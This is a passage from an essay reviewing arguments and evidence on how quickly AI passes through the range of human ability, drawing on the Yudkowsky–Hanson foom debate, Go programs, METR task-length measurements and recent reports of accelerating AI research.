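3. AI development will therefore cross that band quickly, and nothing will stop it at the top.
4. Self-play in Go shows this happening.
5. General AI will behave the same way.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* turns this into a warning about forecasts. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. If the gap between the average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, AI might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day, though many people would expect the second step to take until 2050.

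Even if this argument is flawed, AI could pass through the human range quickly for other reasons, such as a sudden rise in spending.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky returned to an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for one AI's abilities shooting up in a very short time). As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson expected AI progress to depend on knowledge built up in each field and on specialised components from many companies, so that no single laboratory could get far ahead.

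AlphaGo Zero seemed to contradict this. It discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. It was simpler than earlier versions and came from one laboratory. Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years, although no program had improved its own design. He had expected self-improvement to be the main cause of such rapid gains, and had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

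Hanson replied that the disagreement was about how fast one system could improve, relative to the rest of the world, across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these tools. Most practical software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and Hanson expected general AI to need the same complexity. He thought human-level AI might take centuries because past progress, averaged over all fields, had been so slow.

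Hanson was right that a program that plays only Go is weak evidence about broad ability. Much of the fast progress in Go also came from DeepMind's unusual investment rather than from the program's simple design. But one reader pointed out that earlier Go programs had been the kind of complicated combination Hanson described, and AlphaGo Zero beat them with fewer parts. Another reader suggested a better test, which is whether AI systems keep becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complicated.

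Language models have since provided much of that evidence, and most of it goes against Hanson. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, attributes modern AI mostly to one fairly simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Developers then use prompts and further training to bring out particular abilities. The same kind of model can write software, hold a conversation and prove theorems.

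In other ways the evidence favours Hanson. Language models learned from accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use, though they absorbed it far faster than any person could. No laboratory has moved far ahead of the rest, either. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

### Similar brains and different abilities

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are nearly identical but denies that this makes the human range easy to cross. Grace imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix the tank in an afternoon, because the slow car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. Someone building a first car from scratch has none of that design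 work, so overtaking the slowest rocket car would not mean that the home-made car was about to catch the fastest one.

People may differ in the same way. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. If many of them affect the brain, people will vary in ability no matter how hard it is to design a better brain, so an engineer can learn very little about that difficulty from the variation.

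Grace also points out that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed dead brains long ago without being close to matching living ones. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which matters most. Grace agreed that this difference was important, and replied that things with similar structures can still differ in important ways.

This is a good reply to the step from similar brains to similar abilities, but it doesn't show that AI will cross the human range slowly. AlphaGo Zero's design was complete before training began, and it went from beginner to champion in a day and a half. A training run is therefore a little like repairing a rocket car, while the decades of work on Go programs are like inventing one. The argument for a fast crossing is much stronger if developers already have a design that can cross the whole range, but they can't be sure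 in advance that they do.

### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives evidence that people's abilities differ widely. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. In chess, Go and checkers, programs took decades to progress from the lower part of the human range to the top.

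Games are the best of this evidence because they show how long development took. A Putnam score depends on how hard that year's problems were, so a zero does not mean that someone has no mathematical ability. A researcher's output depends on many things besides intelligence.

Whether the human range is narrow or wide also depends on what it is compared with. AI Impacts mentions that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres. That difference is large among people but small compared with the speed of a car. AI Impacts compares the human range only with the range of performance below it, and leaves open how much room there is above.

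In chess, the human range runs from about 800 to 2,882 Elo, and the best engines are rated around 3,600. People therefore cover roughly three-quarters of the distance from a beginner to the best engine. Chess may be unusual, because engines could be close to perfect play. Mathematics and engineering have no known limit of this kind, so the room for improvement beyond human level could be much larger there.

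The human range in chess may be wide because brains did not evolve to play it. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* compares a chess player to a child whose parents have locked a powerful computer so that it only runs Minecraft. The child needs a calculator and has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, which works but is very slow. If weak chess players use their brains this inefficiently, the human range could be wide in chess and narrow in tasks that brains evolved for.

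The essay gives driving as a reason to doubt this explanation, since driving relies on seeing and moving. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time at a level between the worst and best human drivers. They eventually improved, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes them as safer than humans.

A wide human range is not necessarily reassuring either. The essay also covers the case where people are so far above other animals that even the differences between people are huge. AI might then take many years to get from an average person to Einstein. But evolution would have increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

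### People who have trained equally hard

The chess and Go comparisons are between beginners and champions, who differ in practice as well as talent. Someone who believes the human range is narrow can reply that we should compare people who have trained equally hard.

A participant in an online discussion of AlphaGo guessed that the median person could reach a few amateur dan in Go with enough practice. If so, about ten stones would separate an unusually weak player from the best human, compared with about 36 stones for the full span of amateur ranks. Nobody has tested this guess by having a random sample of people study Go for years.

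A ten-stone gap can still take a long time to close. The same participant guessed that doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's adds about one stone, so gaining ten stones would require a network about 1,000 times as large (2¹⁰ = 1,024). That would take ten years if a developer doubled the network every year, or two and a half if they doubled it every three months. In practice, the best Go programs went from amateur 4 or 5 dan in 2012 to the level of the best human in 2016.

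Comparing people with equal training tests Yudkowsky's claim more fairly, because it comes closer to isolating differences between brains. But the wider range matters more for estimating how long AI will be useful to beginners before it can replace experts.

### What carries over from board games

Even if the human range were narrow, Go might be a poor guide to how fast AI will cross it elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero had an exact simulator, a clear result at the end of every game and unlimited practice, and few other tasks offer all three.

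| Task | Exact rules to practise on | What shows success | Supply of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | The rules, at the end of each game | Unlimited |
| Computer-checked proofs | Yes | The proof checker, when the proof is complete | Unlimited attempts, but someone must supply the problems |
| Hurricane forecasts | No | Measurements, within days | At most about a hundred new storms a year |
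| Original research | No | Expert judgement, sometimes years later | Slow and expensive |

The case for extending Go's lesson is strongest for mathematical proofs, where AI has gone from a math Olympiad silver medal to solving famous open problems in little more than two years. The case is much weaker for tasks where practice is slow or nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI can't go far beyond people by learning from human data alone. They want AI agents to learn over long periods from the effects of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials might learn from tests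 of their strength.

This would remove the need for an exact simulator, but not for practice or for a good measure of success. Silver and Sutton point out that physical experience takes time, which could slow AI progress. If one materials test takes a day, a thousand laboratories each running one at a time would need more than 13 years to complete 4.9 million tests, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. A well-chosen test may teach a system more than a game of Go does, so the system might need fewer of them. Measurements can also mislead. A lower heart rate is often a sign of better health, but not if the assistant achieves it with a dangerous drug. Silver and Sutton suggest using people's feedback to adjust which measurements count.

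Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster on tasks with verifiable answers than on open-ended ones, and call the gap a "growing chasm." When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. These early results show why success in mathematics is not enough to predict success in research generally, but newer models might do better, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with them.

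Data from inside one AI company suggest a similar gap. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied. The data cover only a few months, but they come from work people needed done rather than from tasks chosen because a computer could mark them.

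Some people still expect a jump because they think intelligence is simple. They think the mental steps needed for Go might be nearly enough for a wide range of intellectual work, and one discovery could provide the rest. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds this unconvincing, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps were rare. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) AI Impacts adds that even if AlphaZero was a jump, one case would be weak evidence about where to expect the next.

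The claim that jumps are rare is the weak point in this reply. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps when it wrote the page. Its finished study found many more, but in trends picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps.

### Language models in the human range

Language models are a better test of the argument than Go programs because they work on many tasks. On many of these tasks, their performance stayed between beginner and expert level for years.

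The research group METR measures how long a programming task a model can complete, counting the time a human programmer would need for it. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Release | Length of task for a human programmer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
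| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the length doubled about every 4.7 months. The length for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR's range is 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's own estimate of the doubling time fell from about seven months to about three and a half when it counted only recent models.

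These figures show steady and probably accelerating progress, but they don't show where a model ranks among programmers. A beginner might never finish a task that takes an experienced programmer 12 hours, while an expert might finish it in three. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of the work programmers do.

In 2025 an X user wrote that the tiny gap between the "village idiot" and Einstein in Yudkowsky's chart had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that he had underestimated the distance. But the crossing had so far taken about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and he thought that AI had arguably reached the bottom of the range only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. Counting from o1, AI took just under two years to reach a proof of VP ≠ VNP. That is much faster than the crossing in chess, but it covers only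 mathematics.

Several people who discussed this reply thought it understated the mistake. In 2008 Yudkowsky had predicted that a rapid rise in one AI's abilities would take weeks or hours, not years. Others defended the chart, arguing that it was about how much room there is above Einstein rather than how long AI would take to get there. Yudkowsky confirmed that the admission was about time. The 2008 prediction was about a kind of AI that may not exist yet, so language models don't refute it directly, but they do show that a system can talk and reason about almost anything and still take years to go from beginner to expert.

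### Imitation and uneven skills

One explanation for the slow crossing is that language models begin by imitating people. Developers have a huge amount of ordinary writing to train on, so a model quickly learns to write and reason roughly like a typical author. Text that shows an expert's full reasoning is much rarer, and no human text shows how to do better than every human. On this account, these limits in the data slowed the models within the human range. AlphaGo Zero never learned from human games, so this limit did not apply to it.

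If this is right, models should improve faster when they learn from practice with checkable answers, and there is some evidence that they do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two predicted text about equally well after their initial training, but GPT-4o's overall capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

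Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around when developers began using much more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. The study's fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. This fits the idea that models improve most on the kinds of task they have practised.

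One critic of the imitation account objected that there is no clear slowdown to explain, because performance has risen fairly steadily as developers used more compute. Supporters reply that they mean a different pattern, in which a single training run takes a model from random output to something like human ability within months, but going further has taken years of new research. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to far beyond human performance in one run, without a change of method, but no published language-model run has done this across a broad range of tasks.

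Another possibility is that "the human range" is an average over very uneven skills. Language models know far more facts than any person and write much faster, but they can fail at things most adults find easy. The average of these strengths and weaknesses may stay inside the human range for years, even if the model passes through that range quickly on each skill. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* calls it surprising that such averages fall within the human range so often.

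Uneven skills could still cause a sudden change in the economy. A system that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than the person at most parts. AI Impacts doubts that the change would usually be this sudden, because people can use a new tool for the parts it does well and do the rest themselves.

### Whether progress is speeding up

Even if AI has taken years to get through the human range, it might advance more quickly once past it. Recent measurements from the leading companies conflict on this.

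OpenAI's data cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that first produced major mathematical results about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent, on average, to choosing the next fragment of text from 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing from 2.1.

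Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it did in five years at the old one. Counted the same way as AlphaGo's jump, that puts the loss about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend.

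The old rate is a poor baseline, though. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nearly as much as the fitted line gives for the whole period before February 2026. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5, so the loss was then falling at least half as fast as in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training. Progress in pretraining looks like a long pause followed by a burst, rather than a steady trend that suddenly broke.

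gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, offers an ordinary explanation for the burst. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then two years of research results and unused computing power came together in a few models. OpenAI's own account is similar. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. If so, the closest parallel in Go is with DeepMind's spending, rather than with anything special about the human level.

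Pretraining loss also has no marked human level. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI expects further new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it misses the stage of training that most resembles self-play.

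Google DeepMind reported steadier progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, with no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The companies measure different things, so both reports could be accurate. DeepMind's view may also be changing. In an interview that The News International covered in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

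METR found stronger signs of such a feedback loop at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that the company's AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup.

Go had no such feedback loop. AlphaGo Zero improved its own play, but people designed every new version. A general AI that can do AI research might therefore move beyond the human range faster than Go programs did, even if that range is wide. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common and that very few run far or fast enough to dominate everything else. A doubling in speed at one company is too little evidence to tell whether this loop will do so, especially if AI remains much better at tasks with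 checkable answers than at deciding what research to do.
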